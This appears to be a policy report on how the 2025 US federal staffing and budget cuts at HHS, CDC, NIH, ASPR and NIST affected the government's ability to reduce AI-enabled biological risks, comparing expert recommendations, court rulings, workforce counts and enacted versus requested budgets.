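# How the 2025 US federal staff and budget cuts affected work on AI and biological threats

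## What expert reports asked the government to do, 2023–2025

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent harm from dangerous microbes and toxins, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. No single agency runs it in the United States. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former senior officials, counted 15 federal departments, nine independent agencies and one independent institution with duties in the field in *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024). Some fund research on pathogens and inspect the laboratories that hold them. Others watch for outbreaks, buy vaccines and drugs in advance, or represent the country under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying compliance.

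In 2025 the second Trump administration cut staff, grants and budgets across many of these agencies. It also withdrew some policies and closed some offices by written decision. Over the previous two years, several expert bodies had warned that artificial intelligence might make biological weapons easier to build, and had asked the government to take on new work in response. That work requires AI-biosecurity capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal authority and technical tools with which government can find and reduce biological risks that AI may increase.

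### How AI could raise biological risk

Building a biological weapon has always taken skilled people. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the teams have become smaller. The US weapons program of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s, had fewer than two dozen technical members, and its biological attacks failed.

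A chatbot might supply some of the missing skill. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which companies train on enormous quantities of text, and a novice can ask them about laboratory work. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In April researchers from SecureBio, MIT and elsewhere reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. By July OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution. None of this proves that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work, because a written test measures the quality of advice, and much laboratory skill comes from practice that nobody writes down.

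A separate worry is that more capable successors to today's biological design tools could help someone design a pathogen worse than those found in nature. Developers train these tools on biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein shapes, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose new ones. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced in February 2025, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes, and researchers have used it to predict which mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer are likely to be harmful.

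In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins explains why the difference between chatbots and biological models matters for policy. Chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, perhaps with a known pathogen for which vaccines or drugs already exist. Some biological models could also make the worst possible attack more harmful, because existing vaccines, drugs and detection methods might fail against a new pathogen. She adds that the difference is shrinking because language models can now work directly with biological models.

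The size of these dangers is disputed, even among experts who want the government to act. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofit institutions that advise the government, studied AI design tools. Its March 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, examined what AI adds to three harmful uses. It found that existing tools could design or redesign toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. The tools might model a few features linked to a pathogen's severity, though the data are thin and the biology is complicated. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data set that could be used to train one. Someone would still have to make and test any designed organism, and AI did not necessarily make that easier. Because the committee concentrated on design tools, its findings do little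 to settle the worry about chatbots.

In *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal and called any attempt to predict exactly how and when catastrophic risks would develop "a fool's errand." In April 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described the present risks as low but warned that AI and biology were both changing rapidly.

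Later assessments are more concerned about chatbots. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (July 2026) says that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated in November) is more guarded, saying that AI-generated designs may not work at all and may pose no actual risk.

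The doubters still saw reasons to act. CNAS wanted policymakers to strengthen the country's defenses early so that a sudden advance would not catch them off guard. I think the stronger argument is that outbreak detection, vaccines and drugs are worth having against natural disease, whatever the size of the AI risk.

### Who asked, and when

The earliest of the main reports is *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, launched it in London in October 2023 alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. NTI asked governments, industry and scientists for new forms of oversight and technical safeguards, while acknowledging that experts disagreed about the level of risk and which tools were most dangerous. Helena, an organization that brings experts together on global problems,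 published a statement that year, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*.

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safety of AI. He told the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, with a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also led to the April 2024 framework under which agencies that fund life science research were to require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

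The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense released its Blueprint, with 36 recommendations and 185 action items, on 7 May 2024. CNAS published its report on 13 August.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, a policy decision that did not cut staff at any agency. The National Academies committee still published its study on 14 March 2025 (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*), and the study's text describes the order in the present tense.

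The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in the defense act for fiscal year 2022, issued its final report on 8 April 2025, after the cuts had begun. BioCentury reported that the commissioners had finished the work in 2024, before the administration froze research grants and pushed out staff at the health agencies. However, the biosecurity chapter mentions the state of screening rules in February 2025.

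The cuts can't explain any failure to act on these reports before the administration changed. Agencies had about fifteen months before then to act on NTI's report, eight for the Blueprint and five for the CNAS study. The two 2025 reports came out when agencies were already losing staff.

Much of the neglect also began long before 2025. In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology reported that the government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening gene orders and ten years to modernize its oversight of high-risk research. The Bipartisan Commission believed that prompt action on the 33 recommendations in its first Blueprint, published in 2015, would have spared the country much of the toll of COVID-19. A request that nobody acted on in 2015 or 2024 is poor evidence of what the cuts changed in 2025. The cuts matter more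 where an agency was already doing the requested work.

### Six functions

The requests fall into six functions of government, and the sorting matters because each depends on different agencies.

Model testing means measuring whether an AI model gives meaningful help with dangerous biological work. CNAS asked for regular, rigorous assessments of general-purpose models. In the longer term, it asked officials to consider licensing a narrow set of design tools if catastrophic capabilities began to appear. The National Academies committee proposed an "if-then" strategy to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body that the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The committee recommended tracking what data become available, because new AI capabilities depend on data. This way, nobody has to forecast when those capabilities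 will arrive. For example, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, became possible only after scientists had collected about 200,000 known structures in a public archive. Under the strategy, if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and severity of disease, testers should check whether models can predict or design that severity. If a model can reliably generate a new virus that replicates, they should assess the risk of biological weapons.

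Laboratories can turn digital designs into physical DNA and RNA by ordering from commercial suppliers. Synthesis screening means checking both the order and the customer before anything ships. The Bipartisan Commission asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to update the screening standards every four years and Congress to require recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that meet them. The emerging biotechnology commission called for enforcement because the standards were still voluntary. The National Academies committee was more reserved, calling screening an imperfect control point. It noted that the function of an AI-designed sequence is hard to infer and asked for research into better methods.

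The reports asked the government to both fund and regulate research. The National Academies committee urged agencies to keep funding work on infectious agents and to treat their biological databases as strategic assets. The Bipartisan Commission sought an overhaul of the Federal Select Agent Program, through which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture control who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. It also found that the National Science Foundation had confusing rules on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties. The emerging biotechnology commission went furthest, proposing a single body in the Commerce Department to take over the select agent rules, enforce gene synthesis screening and license high-containment laboratories. It complained that inspectors from several agencies visit the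 same laboratory on different schedules and ask the same questions.

Biosurveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health and environmental data to catch outbreaks early. The National Academies committee asked for investment in biosurveillance networks run through the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, in cooperation with health agencies abroad. AI can help detect outbreaks. HealthMap, an automated system that scans public reports, picked up early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. But such systems need data, and public health agencies supply much of it. The Bipartisan Commission called BioWatch, Homeland Security's network for detecting airborne pathogens in large cities, "a waste of money" and wanted the department to replace it.

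For medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, tests and equipment, the National Academies committee recommended that the health and defense departments fund AI-assisted design, and that the government prepare a public–private partnership that could start work at once in an emergency. The committee argued that this would speed up the response. In 2020 scientists published the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein six weeks after the virus's genetic sequence became public, and the committee expected current tools to predict a similar structure in hours. The Bipartisan Commission asked for multi-year funding because Congress tends to pay for countermeasures in a crisis and then lose interest, a cycle of "panic and neglect," a phrase highlighted in Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024).

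The Bipartisan Commission made the most specific requests on treaty diplomacy. It asked the State Department to strengthen its staff support for the Biological Weapons Convention and to lead the development of a way to verify compliance. The treaty's support unit had three employees, and the commission proposed that each of the 15 members of the UN Security Council provide at least one more.

| Function | Who asked | Main agencies responsible |
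|---|---|---|
| Model testing | CNAS; National Academies; Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense; AI Action Plan | CAISI; Defense Department |
| Synthesis screening | Executive Order 14110; Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense; CNAS; National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology; AI Action Plan | Office of Science and Technology Policy; health and commerce departments; agencies that fund research |
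| Research and its oversight | National Academies; Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense; National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | National Institutes of Health; National Science Foundation; CDC; Department of Agriculture |
| Biosurveillance | National Academies; Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | CDC; Department of Agriculture; Homeland Security |
| Medical countermeasures | National Academies; Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority; National Institutes of Health; Defense Department |
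| Treaty diplomacy | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | State Department |

One request, for stronger White House leadership, applies to all six. It was the Blueprint's first recommendation, on the ground that no department can give orders to another. According to the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, as many as thirty White House staff worked on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. The *Washington Post* reported that after the cuts there were times when no official worked exclusively on it. The Atlantic Council piece criticizes how few people were left, but not the whole reorganization, since moving pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council put it beside the rest of biodefense.

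### What the AI Action Plan renewed

The administration took up several of these requests in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The biosecurity section contains three actions. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and this requirement would be enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation. The Office of Science and Technology Policy would bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. CAISI would work with security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain national security evaluations of AI models. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration gave CAISI the lead in testing the most advanced models and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

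The plan's three biosecurity actions all concern model testing or synthesis screening. None covers outbreak detection, countermeasures or the treaty, though the experts had treated the first two as part of the response to AI. Hopkins welcomed the plan and recommended that CAISI concentrate on pandemic-level risks, because dozens of separate evaluations would be costly to sustain and could divert attention to smaller dangers.

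Some members of Congress introduced bills on four priorities shared by the plan and the commission on emerging biotechnology, according to ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership*. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service still found no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the rules on select agents.

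CSIS also supported the plan, but its first recommendation was about funding. The administration had proposed cutting the budgets of CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both of which were central to carrying out the plan.

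## How a federal program loses people, money or its mandate

The budget cuts that CSIS objected to were only proposals, and most of the people who left federal agencies in 2025 did not leave because of them. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, the president's request for fiscal year 2026 would have shrunk the federal workforce by about 6 percent. By November 2025 the administration had already cut it by nearly 10 percent, mostly before the fiscal year began or Congress had finished the spending bills. The center is a think tank critical of the cuts, but its numbers come from government personnel data.

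A program could keep its legal duties and its budget but stop working because it had lost its staff. Who can repair a program depends on how it lost the people or money. For example, a court can cancel a layoff notice, but no one can force a retired virologist to return.

### Taking away staff

Recent hires were the easiest to remove. New civil servants serve a probationary or trial period, generally one or two years, as do newly promoted supervisors. In early 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, directed agencies to dismiss these employees en masse, sparing only the highest performers in "mission critical" work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Two courts ordered about 20 agencies to rehire them, but higher courts suspended both orders. In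 September 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that OPM had illegally taken over powers that belonged to the agencies. He did not order reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). The government appealed, and in August 2026 its lawyers argued that the 25,000 workers were "simply out of luck," according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

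*Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, gives a much smaller number, about 6,700 probationary terminations in 2025 at the 22 large agencies that supplied data. Some of the difference probably comes from people who returned under the court orders and later left in another way.

Many more people accepted an offer to leave. On 28 January 2025 the administration announced a deferred resignation program, nicknamed "Fork in the Road," which let employees who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September take paid leave until then. About 129,000 people left this way, a third of the nearly 378,000 departures that GAO counted. Agencies canceled some approvals to avoid critical vacancies, but a departure is hard to reverse once it has happened. Muyskens (2026), in *1st Circ. Wary Of Reinstating 'Fork In The Road' Suit*, described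 an appeals judge asking what would happen if a court struck down the program more than a year after workers had accepted the offer.

A reduction in force (RIF) is the formal procedure an agency uses to abolish positions and lay off the people in them. The legal grounds are reorganization, reduced funding or reduced workload. In February 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14210, which directed agencies to begin "large-scale" layoffs and concentrate them in operations that his administration was suspending or closing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) paused layoffs at about 20 agencies in May, after unions challenged the order. The Supreme Court suspended the pause in July while the lawsuit continued.

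Layoffs led to the most litigation but accounted for few of the departures. GAO counted 6,331 people who lost their jobs through a reduction in force in 2025, about 2 percent of those who left, while 83 percent resigned or retired. Layoffs can still affect a particular program more than their small share suggests, because an agency can abolish a whole office in one decision, whereas resignations depend on which offices people choose to leave.

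Congress can limit layoffs by writing an agency's protections into law. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In September 2026, Judge Susan Illston relied on those protections when she ruled that a plan to halve FEMA's staff was unlawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). She wrote that the 50% figure appeared "as if pulled from thin air." The department had never fully carried out the plan, and she left the remedy for the parties to discuss.

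Reorganization means moving, merging or closing offices. It often comes with layoffs and raises a separate legal question about how far a department may rearrange agencies that Congress created. A secretary can reverse a reorganization by memo, but the people who knew how to run the affected offices may not return.

These losses lasted longer because the administration also froze hiring, except for some jobs in national security, public safety and immigration enforcement. By June 2026 it had extended the freeze indefinitely. The Department of Homeland Security, which hired 25,728 people in 2025, shrank by only 1 percent. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hired 2,884 while 21,438 left.

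### Taking away money or the mandate

An agency can terminate a grant early. The agency may keep all its own staff, because the loss falls on the university, state health department or company that was paying people with the money. The agency can restore the grant, and recipients can sue, as researchers and states did over terminations at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Even if the money returns, a laboratory that has dismissed its technicians may have to hire and train new ones.

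Withholding happens earlier, before the money reaches anyone. In early 2025 the White House budget office ordered a "temporary pause" on federal spending, then formally withdrew the memo. An appeals court let stand a finding that the withdrawal was "in name only" because agencies were still freezing money, according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court signs off on blocking Trump's 'categorical' spending freeze*. The judges upheld most of the orders against the freeze but struck out the part that required agencies to pay specific sums to the states. A court may therefore forbid a blanket freeze without making an agency pay a particular sum. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 also requires a president who wants to cancel funding to ask Congress first.

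A president can withdraw a policy set by executive order by signing another order. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order, for example, removed the instruction to require safety test reports from AI developers. The same president or a successor can reinstate the policy with a new order, and Congress can put it into a statute, which an executive order cannot revoke. Agencies cannot restore a presidential instruction, but they may continue similar work under other powers.

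### The health department in 2025

HHS includes the CDC, NIH and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which manages medical supplies for emergencies. Nearly all of these measures affected HHS within a year.

On 27 March 2025 HHS announced a restructuring that it expected to save $1.8 billion a year (HHS, 2025). The department would shrink from 82,000 full-time employees to 62,000, with about 10,000 leaving under the new plan and the rest through earlier departures, including deferred resignations. It would also merge 28 divisions into 15 and cut its regional offices from ten to five.

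HHS said in a fact sheet that the Food and Drug Administration would lose about 3,500 people, CDC 2,400 and NIH 1,200, which together made up most of the layoffs. It said that CDC would return to its core mission of responding to outbreaks and would absorb ASPR. Counting the roughly 1,000 people arriving from ASPR, HHS put CDC's net loss at only 1,400, but the transfer would not add anyone to the country's emergency staff.

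Layoff notices began to reach employees on 1 April. Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. soon said that the department might reinstate 20 percent of those fired because of mistakes, according to the Associated Press' *HHS Layoffs Were Likely Unlawful and Must Be Halted, US Judge Says*. That would have been about 2,000 people. By the beginning of July, the department had rescinded nearly 800 notices, according to Pazanowski (2025) in *Kennedy's HHS Firings, 'Dismantling' Halted by Federal Court*.

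Meanwhile, nineteen states and the District of Columbia had sued. On 1 July, Judge Melissa DuBose in Rhode Island granted a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks an action while a case proceeds. She wrote that the executive branch may not make "wholesale changes to the structure and function of the agencies created by Congress," and she found no "reasoned explanation" for the cuts, according to MS NOW's *Judge preliminarily halts mass terminations and restructuring*. The government argued in its *Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2025) that the Supreme Court had already suspended injunctions in two closely related cases. The appeals court left DuBose's order in place.

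The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island's *Order* (2025), issued on 12 August, revised the injunction after both sides asked for clarification. The revised injunction applied only to parts of CDC, the Office of Head Start and its regional staff, the Center for Tobacco Products and one data division, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump HHS Fails to Wipe Away Injunction in Workforce Firing Row*. That list does not include NIH or ASPR. Once the Supreme Court had lifted the wider California order, HHS could complete layoffs elsewhere. GAO counted 4,299 employees who left the department through a RIF between 29 June and 4 October, about two thirds of all the RIF departures it found across the government that year. In April 2026 Judge DuBose refused to dismiss the states' case, according to Law360's *State of New York et al v. Kennedy et al*, so the legality of the restructuring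 remained unsettled.

When funding lapsed on 1 October 2025 and much of the government shut down, the administration told agencies to lay off staff in programs that did not fit the president's agenda. Notices went out from 10 October to about 4,200 people at seven agencies, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*. About 1,760 HHS employees received them. A California judge stopped the layoffs with a temporary order on 15 October and extended the block on 28 October.

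The law that reopened the government on 12 November then voided any RIF action taken from 1 October to that date. According to *Reduction in Force Actions Affected by Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (Hinton, 2025), OPM's guidance on the law, agencies had to restore the pay, grade, duty station and other terms that affected employees had on 30 September, with back pay, and could not start new RIFs before 31 January 2026.

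HHS reinstated all 954 employees whose layoff notices were still in effect, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reinstates all workers laid off during shutdown*. BenefitsPRO reported in *HHS rescinds layoffs for employees following federal court injunction* (2025) that about 600 of them worked at CDC. Congress later extended the ban on federal layoffs through 13 February, according to Government Executive's *Congress paused all federal layoffs for 3 months* (2026). In September 2026 the unions won a settlement that requires the administration to rescind its guidance authorizing layoffs during shutdowns.

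The November law did not help people who had received notices in April. It also allowed agencies to dismiss probationary staff and let temporary appointments expire, and the health agencies had already lost people in both ways.

### How many people remained

GAO counted 74,795 HHS employees as of 10 January 2026, about 18,200 fewer than in December 2024. The department came close to its planned reduction of 20,000, even though a court blocked part of the layoffs. The comparison is rough because the planned figure covered only full-time staff.

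CDC had 12,820 employees in 2024 and 10,054 at the start of 2026, according to OPM data published by the Partnership to End Addiction (2026). GAO puts the remaining workforce at 9,737, so the loss is between 22 and 24 percent, depending on which final count is used. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked* (2026) reports that NIH's workforce fell by about 20 percent. GAO counted 16,849 NIH employees in January 2026, which implies a starting workforce of roughly 21,000.

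| Agency | Before the cuts | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HHS | 93,035 (December 2024) | 74,795 |
| CDC | 12,820 (2024) | 9,737 |
| NIH | roughly 21,000 (calculated) | 16,849 |
| ASPR | about 1,000 (HHS, March 2025) | no separate figure from GAO |
| NIST | no separate figure from GAO; Commerce Department 48,804 | no separate figure from GAO; Commerce Department 41,606 |

GAO gives separate staffing figures only for components that had more than 10,000 employees at the end of fiscal year 2024, so it has none for ASPR or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, lost 15 percent of its staff, but NIST's own loss can't be calculated from that figure.

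CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* (2026) gives a more recent but unofficial count of CDC staff. The analysis, confirmed by the employees' union, estimated that 8,895 people were actively working there in May 2026, down from 12,705 in March 2025. Of the 3,539 who had left, 857 had retired voluntarily, 837 had quit, and 642 had reached the end of an appointment or left for other reasons. Only 572 had been laid off, so even a complete court victory over the layoffs would bring back only about one in six of those who left.

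Another 271 people were on paid leave because of a court order, and the agency would not let them work. GAO counts employees in pay status, which should include people on paid leave, so official headcounts can overstate how many are working.

Hiring has replaced few of those who left. CDC hired 95 people from January to July 2026, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The union that did the analysis calculated that these hires equal 16.5 percent of the number laid off, but they equal closer to 3 percent of everyone who had left by May.

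### Telling a weakened program from an ended one

This report sorts the programs that follow by whether a written decision ended the mandate, whether the law still provides the money, whether the agency is spending it, and whether there are staff to do the work.

To compare the answers, suppose Congress has assigned a health agency to sequence flu viruses from farms, and an office of 20 people does the work on $10 million a year. Four things might happen to the program.

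| What happens | Written decision against the work? | Money in law? | Agency spending it? | Enough staff? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen people resign and the agency does not replace them | No | Yes | Partly | No | Weakened by lost resources |
| The secretary suspends sequencing by memo; all 20 stay on other duties | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Ended by policy |
| Fourteen people resign, and then the secretary suspends the work | Yes | Yes | No | No | Both |
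| The secretary withdraws the memo, the agency fills the 14 posts and sequencing resumes | Withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restored |

If the secretary withdraws the memo but leaves the posts empty, the program remains weakened. If Congress removes the $10 million, the office will probably close for lack of an appropriation, which only Congress can restore.

Funding in law is easy to confirm, but spending is not. President Trump signed full-year funding for HHS on 3 February 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Government reopens after partial shutdown* reported. Agencies need staff to turn such funding into contracts and grants, so a program that keeps all its scientists can still have trouble spending its budget. Of the 807 employees NIH lost to layoffs, 340 worked in contracting and program management, according to APS News (2026).

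Whether a program has enough staff is also a judgment. When a department loses 20 percent of its staff, any one of its laboratories may have lost nobody or its only specialist. Counts of samples tested, inspections finished or contracts signed are better evidence than department-wide staff losses.

### When the mandate outlives the office

A program can keep its legal duties and funding after everyone who did the work has gone. ABC News reported that the CDC union counts roughly 50 programs close to this point, with full funding from Congress but few staff, and calls them "zombie" programs. The union's largest example is the Office of Smoking and Health, which has a $246 million budget. The union says the office's programs are on hold or depend on contractors, while its permanent staff are on paid leave and are not allowed to work. HHS replied that CDC "continues to deliver on its critical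 public health responsibilities" and is hiring strategically.

The union has an interest in its members' jobs. The programs it named also deal with matters such as smoking, epilepsy and maternal health, so the count doesn't measure what happened to outbreak detection. It does show that a program can be funded by law and still have no staff, so funding alone is a poor test of whether a program exists.

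If a department abolished every position in an office at once, the program counts as both weakened by lost resources and closed, even if its mandate stands, because the layoff decision ended its work in practice. If the office emptied through separate resignations, it counts only as weakened, however few people remain, because nobody decided to end its work. A layoff notice concerns jobs, not legal duties, but Executive Order 14210 linked the two by aiming layoffs at operations that the administration was closing.

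Officials can also close a program without putting the decision in writing. *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts* (Manganis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 appeals judges suggested the administration had deliberately issued no written guidance before it began shutting programs targeted in a presidential order, so as to avoid court review. A test that requires a written decision will be too lenient in such a case. If no document has surfaced, the program is fairly described as weakened and without staff, and that label should change if one is found.

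This report counts a cut as reversed only when the staff are back at work or the money is available again. Withdrawing the spending memo changed little while agencies kept freezing money, and rescinding a layoff notice changes little if the employee has already taken another job. The 271 CDC employees on paid leave still have their posts because a court intervened, but this report counts their offices as unstaffed until the agency lets them work.

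## What the budget proposed and what Congress enacted

For fiscal year 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NIH research funding by 41 percent. Congress raised it by 1 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The service found that Congress gave each of the five large research agencies it compared more than the president requested. NIH lost about a fifth of its staff while Congress kept its budget roughly level. In April 2026 the administration asked for many of the same cuts again.

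### From request to appropriation

The president's budget request is due on the first Monday in February, but the one for fiscal year 2027 arrived on 3 April 2026, according to *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies. A request is the White House's proposal to Congress and has no legal force. Duke's Office of Government Relations called it "mostly a wish list" in *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*.

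The House and Senate appropriations committees then write twelve spending bills. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. After that, the White House budget office allocates the money to agencies, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The President's FY27 Budget Request* explains.

If Congress hasn't finished its spending bills by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that mostly keeps agencies at the previous year's funding. Otherwise, funding lapses and much of the government shuts down. Congress used a continuing resolution for all of fiscal year 2025, so agencies received roughly the same funding as in 2024.

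Congress took longer to fund fiscal year 2026. The administration sent it an outline of the proposed budget on 2 May 2025 and the details on 30 May. The law that ended the autumn shutdown was another temporary funding measure, and Congress did not enact full-year funding for HHS until four months into the fiscal year. A separate law funded NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department.

A law often sets one sum for a large group of programs. The committees divide it in tables published alongside the bill, and each agency then submits an operating plan showing what every program will get. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for the 2027 bill keeps a longstanding rule that agencies must submit these plans within 45 days. The committee uses the plan as the baseline when an agency later wants to move money,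 so the plan is a good record of what Congress gave each program.

No single bill pays for biosecurity. NIH, CDC and ASPR are in the health bill, while NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF) are in the one for commerce and science. Other subcommittees write separate bills for the State Department, Defense Department, Department of Agriculture and Homeland Security. Legislators could protect vaccine purchases in one bill and cut laboratory inspections in another without anyone weighing the two together. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) therefore called on the White House to submit a single, integrated biodefense budget request.

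### What the administration asked for and what it got

The table compares the two requests with what Congress enacted for three budgets. The figures for NIH and NSF are approximate, and some are calculated from percentages and differences published by the Congressional Research Service, Duke and Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

| Budget | FY2025 (about the FY2024 level) | FY2026 requested | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 requested |
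|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $46.5 billion | $27 billion | $47 billion | $41 billion |
| NSF | $9.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.8 billion | $4 billion |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | $240 million | $0 | $240 million | $0 |

The Hospital Preparedness Program is the clearest example of a proposed cut that Congress did not adopt. Through this program, ASPR pays for agreements that help hospitals prepare for emergencies. The program had $240 million in fiscal year 2025, and the administration proposed eliminating it in 2026. Congress instead enacted the same $240 million, according to ASPR's operating plan (2026). The administration again proposed eliminating the program for 2027.

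Congress kept the program's funding at its previous level, although the two budget requests alone would suggest that it had ended. The operating plan doesn't show how much of that money reached hospitals.

The administration proposed a 2027 NIH budget of $41 billion, about 13 percent below the enacted level, after seeking a cut of about two fifths the year before. It also proposed closing three parts of the NIH, including the Fogarty International Center, which supports research and training abroad. It asked to cut the NSF's budget by more than half in both years.

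The 2027 request for HHS as a whole was $111.1 billion, 12.5 percent below the enacted level, according to *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026), from AABB, an association of blood banks and transfusion specialists. The 2026 request had sought a cut of about 25 percent for the department. It also proposed eliminating CDC's Global Health Center and ending US funding for Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, according to the Pandora Report (2025), a biodefense newsletter.

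Published accounts disagree about how much the administration proposed to cut from NIST, so NIST is a poor case for measuring the gap between the budget request and what Congress enacted. A proposed cut also would not by itself show what happened to NIST's AI testing.

### Reading ASPR's budget

ASPR's most relevant work here is on medical countermeasures, which it pays for through three budget lines. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) funds late development of products with little commercial market, Project BioShield buys them, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them.

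For 2027 the administration requested $3.3 billion for ASPR, about $355 million (10 percent) less than Congress had enacted, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The request included larger changes within that total.

| ASPR budget line ($ millions) | FY2025 | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 requested | Change, like for like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 | −290 |
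| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 | −125 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 | 0 |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | 240 | 240 | 0 | −240 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 | +325 |
| ASPR total, including other lines | 3,635 | 3,693 | 3,337 | −356 |

The last column doesn't always match a simple subtraction because the administration wanted to move salaries into a new management line. BARDA appears to lose $396 million, or 38 percent, but about $105 million of that is staff pay that would come from the new line instead. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) adjusts for the move and puts the cut at $290 million, or 31 percent. The stockpile appears to lose $62 million, but its funding would stay the same.

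The name "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" is also misleading, because almost all of the increase under it would go to the Strategic Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients Reserve, a government store of the raw ingredients for essential medicines. The reserve might well help if, for example, imports of antibiotic ingredients stopped, but it would not develop a vaccine against a new pathogen. Apart from this increase, ASPR's budget would fall by about $680 million, or 18 percent, nearly twice the headline cut.

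A much smaller item is more relevant to concerns about AI-designed pathogens. In 2026 BARDA had $10 million set aside for countermeasures against "Disease X," a name for a future disease not yet identified. The 2027 request sets aside nothing for it. BARDA could still pay for such work from its general budget, but that budget would be smaller.

Congress increased all three main countermeasure budget lines for 2026, by $35 million for BARDA, $25 million for BioShield and $20 million for the stockpile. These increases were between 2 and 3.5 percent, so inflation would have offset much of them.

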